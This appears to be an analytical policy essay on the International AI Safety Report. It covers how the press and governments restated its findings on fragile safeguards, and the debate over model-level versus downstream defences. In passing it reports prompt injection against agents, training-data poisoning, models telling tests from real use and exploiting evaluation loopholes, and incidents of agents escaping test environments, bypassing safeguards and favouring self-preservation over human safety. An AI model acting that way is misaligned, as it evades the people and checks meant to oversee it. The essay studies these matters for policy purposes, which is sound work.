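A decision can be urgent even when the danger is uncertain, so the dilemma lets the report sound urgent without claiming that serious harm is happening or will happen. The section on weapons, for example, says there are "urgent policy challenges" if rapid progress continues. Similarly, if the hardware chain heard a rumour that a new tool opened its best-selling lock, it would have to decide quickly whether to stop selling the lock, even if no burglar had used the tool. Discussing OpenAI's o3 in his note at the front, Bengio also writes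 that there was no information to confirm or rule out major new risks, and that studying what such progress meant for safety was an urgent priority.

The report describes the dilemma but leaves policymakers to decide how cautious to be. Its experts disagreed widely about the danger. Some thought that risks such as AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks were decades away, while others thought AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years.

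The wording still favours early action. At worst, a government that acts too soon adopts measures that are "ineffective or unnecessary", while one that waits may find that reducing the risk has become "impossible". The passage leaves out most of the harm early action can do, such as preventing researchers from getting answers to legitimate questions or small companies from using open models. The dilemma is therefore a poor basis for deciding when to act, though it fairly describes why the decision is hard. The report discusses some of these harms elsewhere, but it puts a full assessment of AI's benefits outside its scope and says policymakers should weigh those benefits too.

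The second edition is a little more balanced. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that acting too early can lead to "entrenching ineffective interventions", recognising that a bad rule may stay in force for years and take the place of a better one.

### Ways around the dilemma

The International AI Safety Report 2025 describes two arrangements that might make the dilemma less severe. In an "if-then commitment", a company commits in advance to adding certain safeguards if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. In a "safety case", which is common in aviation and defence, the developer has to show that its product is acceptably safe before using it.

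A government that chooses between these arrangements is also choosing whether a company can release a model when the evidence is unclear. The company can release it as normal under an if-then commitment, because no test has shown the danger, but not under a safety case, because nobody has shown that the model is safe.

In 2025, several companies responded to the lack of reassuring evidence about biological misuse by releasing their models with additional safeguards rather than withholding them.

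Both arrangements depend on good tests, which have become harder to run. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. In that case, an if-then commitment might not take effect when it should, and a developer's evidence of safety would be less convincing. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such efforts are still voluntary.

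### Whether the model is the right place for defences

Some contributors to the report doubt that better safeguards on models are the main answer to misuse. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group, explained why in *AI safety is not a model property*, published on AI Snake Oil in March 2024. It predates the report and criticizes a common assumption in AI research.

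They argue that a model usually lacks the information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A phishing email, for example, tricks people into opening a malicious link or attachment. An email telling a hardware chain's customers that their order is late, with a link for details, could be genuine or criminal. If it is criminal, the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all.

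This problem would remain even if developers stopped every jailbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that jailbreaks may be fixable, but a criminal who asks for an ordinary-looking email can get help without having to get past any safeguard. The first of the four premises doesn't matter in such cases.

They would instead put most defences "downstream", where attackers try to use what a model has produced. Defences against phishing would include email scanners and lists of known malicious sites, which also work on emails written by people. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which they think models should refuse to produce. They still see a use for red-teaming, but since they think any model can be misused, they want red teams to concentrate on giving early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

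A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, agrees with many of these points but rejects the general rule. It argues that some measures work best on the model and others on the system or at the point of use, so people should choose case by case. This position is closer to the original essay than the two titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor wrote only that defences must "primarily" lie outside models. The two pieces disagree mainly about which kinds of misuse are exceptions.

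Biology is the hardest case. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering to rule out helping a terrorist, because most of a terrorist's questions would be about ordinary science. They also criticised OpenAI's early study of GPT-4 for measuring only access to information.

Later evidence supports both sides. Results from Anthropic's newest filters suggest that a developer can block a lot without refusing a whole subject. But most of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study showed no sign of trouble with safeguards, so much useful help seems to look like ordinary science.

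The 2024 assessment of cyberattacks is now outdated on one point. It cited work that rated the marginal risk of open models as low for automatically finding software flaws. Since then, models have learned to break into whole simulated networks, and the NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. But these developments also make the assessment's advice about early warning look sensible, because it told red teams to look for the ability to automate an attack, from researching the victim to hiding the traces.

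### Between the model and the point of use

Besides training a model to refuse and scanning emails after they arrive, another defense is for a company that runs a closed model to monitor accounts and ban people. Narayanan and Kapoor support this because an analyst who looks at hundreds of requests from one account can judge a person's intentions much better than a model that looks at a single request. An attack that has already happened may provide further evidence. Their criticism therefore applies much more to refusal training than to monitoring.

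John McDermid, another senior adviser to the report, and two colleagues describe a similar divide between professions in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025). They use "downstream" safety to mean what engineers have traditionally assessed, such as how a self-driving car behaves on certain roads at certain speeds. "Upstream" safety concerns what a model might do in general, such as explain how to make a bomb.

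The January 2025 report takes a position between the two. It devotes a long section to training safer models, but it also criticises most evaluations for focusing on the model and neglecting how, where and by whom it will be used. Its idea of defence in depth includes controls outside the AI industry, such as limits on who can buy laboratory equipment and chemicals.

People can also get past downstream defences. Many companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous organism. Language models can direct customers to suppliers that don't check, or suggest ways to fool the screening software. In one study the report cites, some screening programs missed a large share of dangerous DNA that AI tools had redesigned to look unfamiliar. Updated programs could catch about 97% of it, but someone has to keep updating them, much as with defences against jailbreaks.

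The second edition adds a separate section on building societal resilience, which Kapoor and Narayanan would presumably welcome. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani (who was also in the writing group) and Narayanan call for a broad range of defences. Alignment, meaning work to make models behave as people intend, would be only one of them. They describe resilience as the most neglected defence and want it to become central.

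One reason the International AI Safety Report 2025 gives is that very capable models will probably remain widely available. This is a strong point because open models are not far behind closed ones.

But Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit how fast AI transforms society. If they are right, organisations will probably be slow to build better defences too. The January 2025 report makes this point about hospitals and power networks, and gives the example of Heartbleed, a software flaw that left systems exposed for weeks after a fix was available. Anyone who favours resilience therefore also has a reason to keep the safeguards on closed models strong while those defences are being built.

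### The case for acting before proof

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their wider view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet, technologies that changed the world a great deal but remained tools. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic replies that they neglect biosecurity, in the critic's view the most concrete catastrophic risk. Gradual change across the economy offers little reassurance if a single group could cause a pandemic by succeeding once.

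*Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues for early action on these grounds. Scientists had recently shown that AI can help produce new viruses, but an attack might be the only conclusive proof that it can help make biological weapons. Guerra wants layers of defence in place before that ability is beyond doubt or somebody has used it.

People who favour early action don't necessarily want to rely on model safeguards. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats general-purpose models as one of four areas for prevention, alongside biological data, specialised AI tools for biology, and controls on DNA orders and laboratories. It also has chapters on detecting outbreaks, tracing who caused them, and responding and recovering. On biology, the two camps therefore recommend many of the same measures and differ mainly over how much to expect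 from model safeguards.

Arguing from severity can seem to justify almost any precaution if the harm is large enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack would kill a million people and that a safeguard would halve the chance of one. If that chance is one in 10,000 each year, the safeguard saves an average of 50 lives a year. If it is one in ten million, the safeguard saves an average of one life every 20 years. Nobody can distinguish these two cases using the trials so far.

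How much evidence a government needs should therefore depend on what it plans to do. Weak evidence may be enough to justify Anthropic's latest weapons filter, which is cheap to run and which the company could switch off immediately if it proved pointless. Cyber safeguards need a stronger case, because refusals also hinder people who are trying to fix flaws. A ban on publishing powerful models would burden researchers and small companies even more. But since a government can lift a ban and nobody can recall a published model, there is a reason to delay a release when the evidence is evenly balanced, while testers find out more.

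## How governments, advocates and the press cited the findings

Ministers, companies and journalists who cited the International AI Safety Report in 2025 and 2026 mostly repeated its warnings about what AI could do, and paid less attention to its finding that people can get past safeguards. When they did mention safeguards, their claims often differed from the report's. The documents compared below are a small sample, so they show how a claim can change as people repeat it, but not how often that happens.

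A summary has to leave things out, so an omission isn't necessarily a distortion. Suppose a locksmith writes that skilled testers opened half of the locks in a shop within ten tries. "Good locks can still be picked" is a fair summary because it claims no more than the locksmith did. "Burglars can open half of all locks" leaves out that the testers were skilled and that the locks came from one shop. "The shop should stop selling these locks" adds a recommendation the locksmith never made.

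### What people took from the first edition

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, sent the International AI Safety Report 2025 to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, on the day it came out. In his covering letter, Kyle (2025) accurately described it as an evidence base that makes no policy recommendations. He began with the government's plan to use AI for economic growth, and the main finding he passed on was that people will benefit from AI safely only if the risks are managed properly. He didn't mention misuse, jailbreaks or weak safeguards.

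Kyle also credited the report with "significant progress made towards an international consensus" on AI's risks and capabilities. The writers had agreed on how to describe the evidence, but their description includes wide disagreement about how dangerous AI is and how soon it might cause serious harm.

The Associated Press story from the same day, which Newsday carried, opens with AI's potential for "enabling terrorism or running amok". Later in the story, the journalists add qualifications. They explain that AI makes it easier to learn how to make biological or chemical weapons because models can write step-by-step plans, but that it is "unclear how well they capture the practical challenges" of weaponising and delivering the agents. They also quote Bengio on how much the experts disagreed.

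The story doesn't mention refusals or jailbreaks. Readers who know only that models can write plans for weapons might assume that a chatbot will do it for anyone who asks, which makes the danger sound greater than it was. The story also plays down the danger by not telling them that people can get around refusals.

In a statement on the Paris summit of February 2025, Anthropic said the report's experts had highlighted AI's potential to "meaningfully contribute to catastrophic misuse risks" or to a loss of control. The report supports this claim as worded, because it refers only to "potential", but Anthropic left out the disagreement among experts and the mixed evidence on weapons. It also argued that governments should make companies be open about their safety plans and should help measure threats such as cyberattacks and weapons. It introduced the demand for enforcement with "we also believe",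 which presents it as the company's own view.

Anthropic did not mention the finding that leading models, including its own, had weak safeguards. It probably wasn't trying to hide the problem, since it invited the public to attack its new filters that same month. Still, a company has a reason to prefer warnings about dangerous abilities, which make its models sound powerful, to warnings about weak safeguards, which make them sound badly built.

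The Associated Press wrote that 30 countries, including the United States and China, "backed" the report, and the Chair's office uses the same word in its press releases. These countries supported the project, but that does not mean the US and Chinese governments both accepted that safeguards were weak. The November 2025 update, a UK government document under Crown copyright, repeats the disclaimer about governments' views.

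### California and the evidence dilemma

The most detailed use of the first edition came from California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models, and asked three academics and policy experts to lead a study of what the state should do instead. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) based its account of AI's abilities and risks directly on the International AI Safety Report.

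The chapter keeps most of the hedges in the International AI Safety Report 2025. It quotes the passage on the evidence dilemma in full, including the warning that early measures might prove unnecessary. It also separates risks with established evidence of harm, such as scams and sexual images made without consent, from those with "unclear but growing evidence", which include AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. A legislator who read only this chapter would get a fairly accurate idea of what the experts knew.

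Bommasani and colleagues write that some experts think societal-scale harm could arise "within the next few months", whereas the January 2025 text says years. The two reports were only five months apart, so the passing of time alone can't explain the change, which may be a slip. A legislator deciding whether to act in the current session could easily decide differently depending on which version they read.

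The California group's summary is otherwise very close to the International AI Safety Report, perhaps because the group knew the report well and had help that journalists and ministers usually lack. Rishi Bommasani had been in the report's writing group, and Bengio and Arvind Narayanan reviewed a draft of the California study.

Bommasani and colleagues used the dilemma to argue for policies that produce evidence. They recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, that outside researchers get protection when they test models, and that governments collect reports of harm after a model's release. These recommendations, which the panel didn't make, also ease the dilemma a little, because better information is useful whether a risk turns out to be large or small.

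Gathering evidence can also be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the mandatory incident reporting system run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, will cost billions of dollars over ten years. They also point to low compliance with mandatory reporting of bad vaccine reactions. A government could therefore spend heavily on a reporting system and still miss most cases of misuse, especially as criminals won't report themselves.

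They also recommend that policymakers "center their calculus" on marginal risk, with search engines as one possible baseline. This was sensible advice, but following it required estimates of marginal risk that most research at the time didn't provide.

For jailbreaks, Bommasani and colleagues cited other research, which found that a jailbreak written for one language model often works on others. They concluded that someone who discovers a weakness needs a way to tell every affected developer. They also wanted a "safe harbor" for independent testers, because companies often forbid safety research in their terms of service and threaten testers with bans or legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for such protection in March 2024.

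This proposal is closely related to the finding about safeguards, though it is based on other sources. If companies could ban the outsiders who produce most of the evidence, the public would know less about how well safeguards work. The companies disclosed little themselves. In a 2024 index, major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks.

In the final version of June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues also wrote that evidence of weapons risks from novices had grown since their March draft. They cited OpenAI's April statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. They attributed this to the companies' own documents, so they didn't misrepresent the panel. But the companies were extrapolating from tests of models, and the later laboratory trial of mid-2025 chatbots found no significant benefit for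 novices.

Legislators in Illinois and New York were by then considering bills that would require developers to publish safety protocols and undergo annual audits. Neither requirement depends on a precise estimate of how easily people can get past safeguards, and uncertainty about that is, if anything, a reason to want the audits.

### How "sophisticated attackers" became "sophisticated hackers"

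The November 2025 figure that safeguards fail about half of the time is the best-documented case of a claim whose wording changed. It was reworded at each step between the chart in the second update and the press release.

| Where the figure appears | Who attacks | What they achieve | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption of the chart | Not stated | A proportion of attacks succeed within ten attempts | Prompt injection |
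| Main text | "attackers" | "successfully execute such attacks about half the time" | Prompt injection |
| Highlights at the front | "sophisticated attackers" | "bypass safeguards around half of the time" | Prompt injection, but only in the sentence before |
| Press release | "sophisticated hackers" | "break safeguards in roughly 50% of cases" | Not stated |

The last row comes from PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The Chair's office issued this text, so its wording was not the result of a journalist's misunderstanding. It still has some of the hedges, such as "sophisticated" and "roughly", and begins by acknowledging that AI systems have become better at resisting attacks.

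The press release's most serious omission is the kind of attack. The figure came from recorded attacks on AI agents, many of which used hidden instructions, but readers of the press release will probably picture a person asking a chatbot for help with a crime and succeeding half of the time. The highlights had already made this mistake likely by moving "prompt injection" into a separate sentence, and the Chair's office then removed the term.

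"Cases" is also misleading, because a reader could take "50% of cases" to mean half of all attempts. Suppose a benchmark has 40 scenarios and testers try ten attacks on each. If one attack works in 20 of the scenarios and none works in the other 20, the score is 50%, but only 20 of the 400 attacks, or 5%, have succeeded.

The press release also adds the word "just" before "10 attempts", although people had needed many more attempts to develop the attacks. Calling them "hackers" also makes the result sound more alarming, because the word suggests criminals breaking into computers, when the attacks came from entrants in a public competition.

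In the same sentence, the Chair's office wrote that the hackers can also "compromise models" by planting 250 malicious documents in their training data. The update claims only that such documents can make a model misbehave in response to specific prompts. Giving both abilities to the same hackers combined two separate findings and made them sound like evidence of a single, very powerful opponent.

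It would have been more accurate to write that, in tests on AI agents, at least one of ten known attacks worked in about half of the scenarios. This wording is only a few words longer and, though less striking, would be much more useful to a government deciding whether to regulate chatbots or to protect AI agents from malicious web pages.

The Australian government avoided these problems by leaving the number out. Its web page about the report's second update says that safeguards against misuse have improved but "remain fragile against sophisticated attacks and complex tasks". The wording on attacks is a fair summary. "Complex tasks" is less clear, and may refer to the update's concern that safeguards won't carry over as AI systems act more independently in unfamiliar settings. The government also noted that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, and itself concluded only that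 the field needs more research and practical solutions.

### February 2026: "fallible" or "insufficient"?

The second full edition offered a milder claim for journalists to cite. Bengio and colleagues write that technical safeguards "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts", which would be true even of a very good safeguard. They describe the available techniques as useful but imperfect, and judge one method effective at making models resist misuse, though they add that problems with robustness persist.

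The Chair's office hardly mentioned attackers in its press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026). It wrote that many safeguards were improving but that risk management remained "fallible". Its examples were AI systems making things up less often and models changing their behaviour when they recognise a test, neither of which concerns users getting past refusals. Jailbreaks had been in the executive summary a year earlier, but they weren't in the highlights sent to the press in 2026.

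The German technology site heise online called existing safety practices "insufficient" in the headline of its article *AI Safety Report 2026*, and presented this as the report's conclusion. That went further than the report. Whether safety practices are sufficient depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, and the panel left that decision to policymakers. The November update had described significant disagreement about whether current measures were enough.

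The body of the article is more accurate about safeguards, describing them as improving but still possible to circumvent, for example through prompt injection. But its claim that open-weight models are "particularly susceptible to this" mixes up two problems. The main weakness of open models is that people can change the weights and remove the safeguards, as the article's next sentence partly explains. Their safeguards aren't necessarily easier to circumvent with a prompt.

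heise online also writes that the report "calls for" stronger critical infrastructure, tools to detect AI-generated content and institutions that can respond to new threats. The second edition discusses such measures as ways of building resilience, but the writers were not supposed to recommend policy. Translation may be partly to blame, since the English article is an edited translation from German. But a politician could now quote it as evidence that over a hundred experts had demanded these measures.

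The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* says that the report describes the current situation and doesn't make specific recommendations. It also repeats the report's caveats about biological weapons, including that more research is needed to confirm that AI helps substantially more than the internet.

None of the seven takeaways is about jailbreaks. The article mentions AI evading guardrails, but it means a powerful system escaping human control, which is a different problem from a person getting a system that follows instructions to help with a crime. Readers who hear that "guardrails are failing" could take it to mean either problem. The word is also ambiguous because the Associated Press and the California group use it for laws and regulations as well, while the International AI Safety Report's glossary uses it only for constraints built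 into an AI system.

Accurate coverage can also go out of date. The Irish Examiner fairly summarised the February text when it told readers that AI was "not yet capable of fully autonomous cyber-attacks", because systems couldn't carry out long, multi-stage attacks. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had broken through a whole simulated network in all twelve of its runs. Repeating the February statement now would give a false picture of what AI can do, even if the source were cited correctly.

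The Canadian outlet BetaKit came closest to the panel's position on safeguards against weapons. Its article *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains* says that several developers have added such safeguards, but that it is hard to tell how far they will constrain people who mean harm. That sentence condenses a long discussion and keeps its uncertainty. The article is less careful about cybercrime. It calls it "clear" that AI-powered cyberattacks are on the rise, while the Chair's office had said only that criminals were actively using AI in attacks.

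### From "can be circumvented" to "cannot keep pace"

During 2026, official documents increasingly described safeguards as falling behind AI. The United Nations' web page for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the panel's central warning as "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". The panel is separate from the International AI Safety Report, although Bengio co-chairs it. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, opened with a similar claim about frontier AI and people's ability to manage its risks, for which the MPs cited witnesses.

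A month earlier, Rough (2026) had put it less strongly in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs. The briefing described the guardrails and filters on commercial AI systems as "not infallible" and linked to Microsoft's documentation of its own filters.

These phrases sound alike but claim different things.

| Source | Wording in 2026 | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts" | Safeguards sometimes fail |
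| Rough | "not infallible" | Safeguards fail at least occasionally |
| BetaKit | "tough to tell" how far they constrain bad actors | Nobody knows how much harm they prevent |
| heise online | "insufficient" | Safeguards fall short of what people need |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | "cannot keep pace" | AI improves faster than safeguards do |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks" | AI improves faster than risk management does |

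The Library described safeguards as "not infallible", which a single working jailbreak is enough to show. The phrase doesn't indicate how often safeguards fail. An MP who read only the Library's page would have little idea that the UK's own testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried up to the end of 2025.

"Cannot keep pace" needs much more evidence, because it compares two rates of change. This comparison is hard to make, as the UK AI Security Institute's figures show. The time a biological jailbreak took rose from 10 minutes to over seven hours between systems released six months apart, an increase of at least 42 times. At the rate the institute estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete would have grown about 2.4 times in six months.

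The gap between 42 and 2.4 doesn't show that safeguards are well ahead, because the first figure is about attackers' time in biology and the second is about how many hours of cyberattack work a model can do. Seven hours might also be worse protection on a model that can guide someone through a whole attack than 10 minutes was on a model with very little knowledge. The claim about pace may well be true, but jailbreak times alone can't establish it, and the January 2025 finding about "low to moderate effort" doesn't address it.

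"Cannot" is also a stronger claim than "have not". Safeguards that have fallen behind might catch up if companies spent more on them, and Anthropic's pause on general releases in November 2026 was meant to let them catch up. If safeguards can't catch up, a government has a much stronger reason to limit what companies build.

The UN's page also restates the evidence dilemma, but only half of it. It says policymakers need evidence but may find that it is too late to act once the evidence is clear. It omits the International AI Safety Report's warning that early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. Without that warning there is hardly a dilemma, because acting early seems to have no downside.

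Part of the Commons committee's argument concerns a different kind of failure. In their summary, the MPs refer to recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and "bypassed safeguards". In those cases the AI system, not a user, bypassed the safeguards. A filter that blocks questions about weapons wouldn't have stopped an agent from leaving its test environment, so these incidents are poor evidence about jailbreaks.

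### Irreversible release

The committee lists "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release" as one of ten gaps in the UK's rules for AI. It explains in its opening chapter that Chinese developers increasingly publish open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. The International AI Safety Report likewise stresses that nobody can recall a published model.

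The point about timing supports treating open releases separately. Another of the committee's ten gaps is the lack of a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. A regulator with that power could order a company to switch off a closed model months after launch, but any effective check on an open model would have to come before publication.

This reasoning is the committee's own, and the panel reached no verdict on it. The International AI Safety Report describes both the benefits and the risks of open models for policymakers to weigh. The committee also acknowledges that the UK's power is limited in practice, because most of the leading models, open and closed, come from firms based in the United States and China, outside its jurisdiction. A strict British rule on releases would do little about a model that a Chinese company had published. This is one reason the committee also wants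 international cooperation and has asked for evidence on how the UK could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention.

Bommasani and colleagues discuss the same trade-off but write more about the benefits. They associate open models with innovation, competition, privacy and scientific research, but note that malicious actors may find them easier to misuse. They also find that developers of open models are more transparent on average, especially about how they build their models. They point out that the EU's AI Act exempts open models from some transparency duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

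The Chair's office wrote in its November 2025 press release that the narrowing gap between open and closed models was "democratising access" but making it harder to prevent misuse. The release is about as balanced as its source, which is rare for a press release. Defenders and critics of open models could still mislead people by accurately quoting only half of that sentence.

### Bengio's views and the panel's text

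People don't always separate what Bengio says personally from what the panel reports. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a peer said Bengio had reported experiments in which AI systems chose their own preservation over human safety (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). The peer correctly attributed this to Bengio personally, as an "AI pioneer and Turing Award winner". The speech was about loss of control, so it doesn't count as a citation of the panel's findings on misuse.

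In the same speech, the peer said that AI was now "autonomously executing code to breach the security of organisations and nations". The evidence was the espionage campaign that Anthropic had detected in September 2025. The peer did not mention that, in Anthropic's account, people still made the most important decisions, and this omission made the AI system sound far more independent than Anthropic had claimed.

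When the first edition came out, Bengio was careful about his role as Chair, telling the Associated Press that the aim was not to "propose a particular way to evaluate systems" and that policymakers should take stock of the uncertainty. He was much more direct in September 2026. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* called the dangers "real and imminent" and named catastrophic misuse, for example by terrorists, as the first of three global threats. He wanted governments to license frontier AI and require liability insurance, as they do for other hazardous technologies, and to make developers report every security incident.

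Bengio didn't present this as the panel's view or mention its report, and he acknowledged that the future "remains uncertain and debated". Between the two occasions, AI agents had escaped from their test environments and launched cyberattacks without instructions, so he had new evidence as well as a different role. He is entitled to draw conclusions that he couldn't put into a document written on behalf of a hundred experts. But his proposals are likely to be misattributed to the panel when other people introduce him as the Chair of the International AI Safety Report before quoting them.

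Bengio's proposal to the Council that companies "must prove to the public that their products will not be dangerous" is also hard to reconcile with the January 2025 report, which he oversaw. According to the report, computer scientists could not yet guarantee that a given AI system would never do a given thing. Taken literally, his rule would have prevented any company from releasing a leading model. Bengio may regard this as a good reason to hold such models back, or he may have meant something closer to a safety case, since he also said that developers must demonstrate safety to independent experts.
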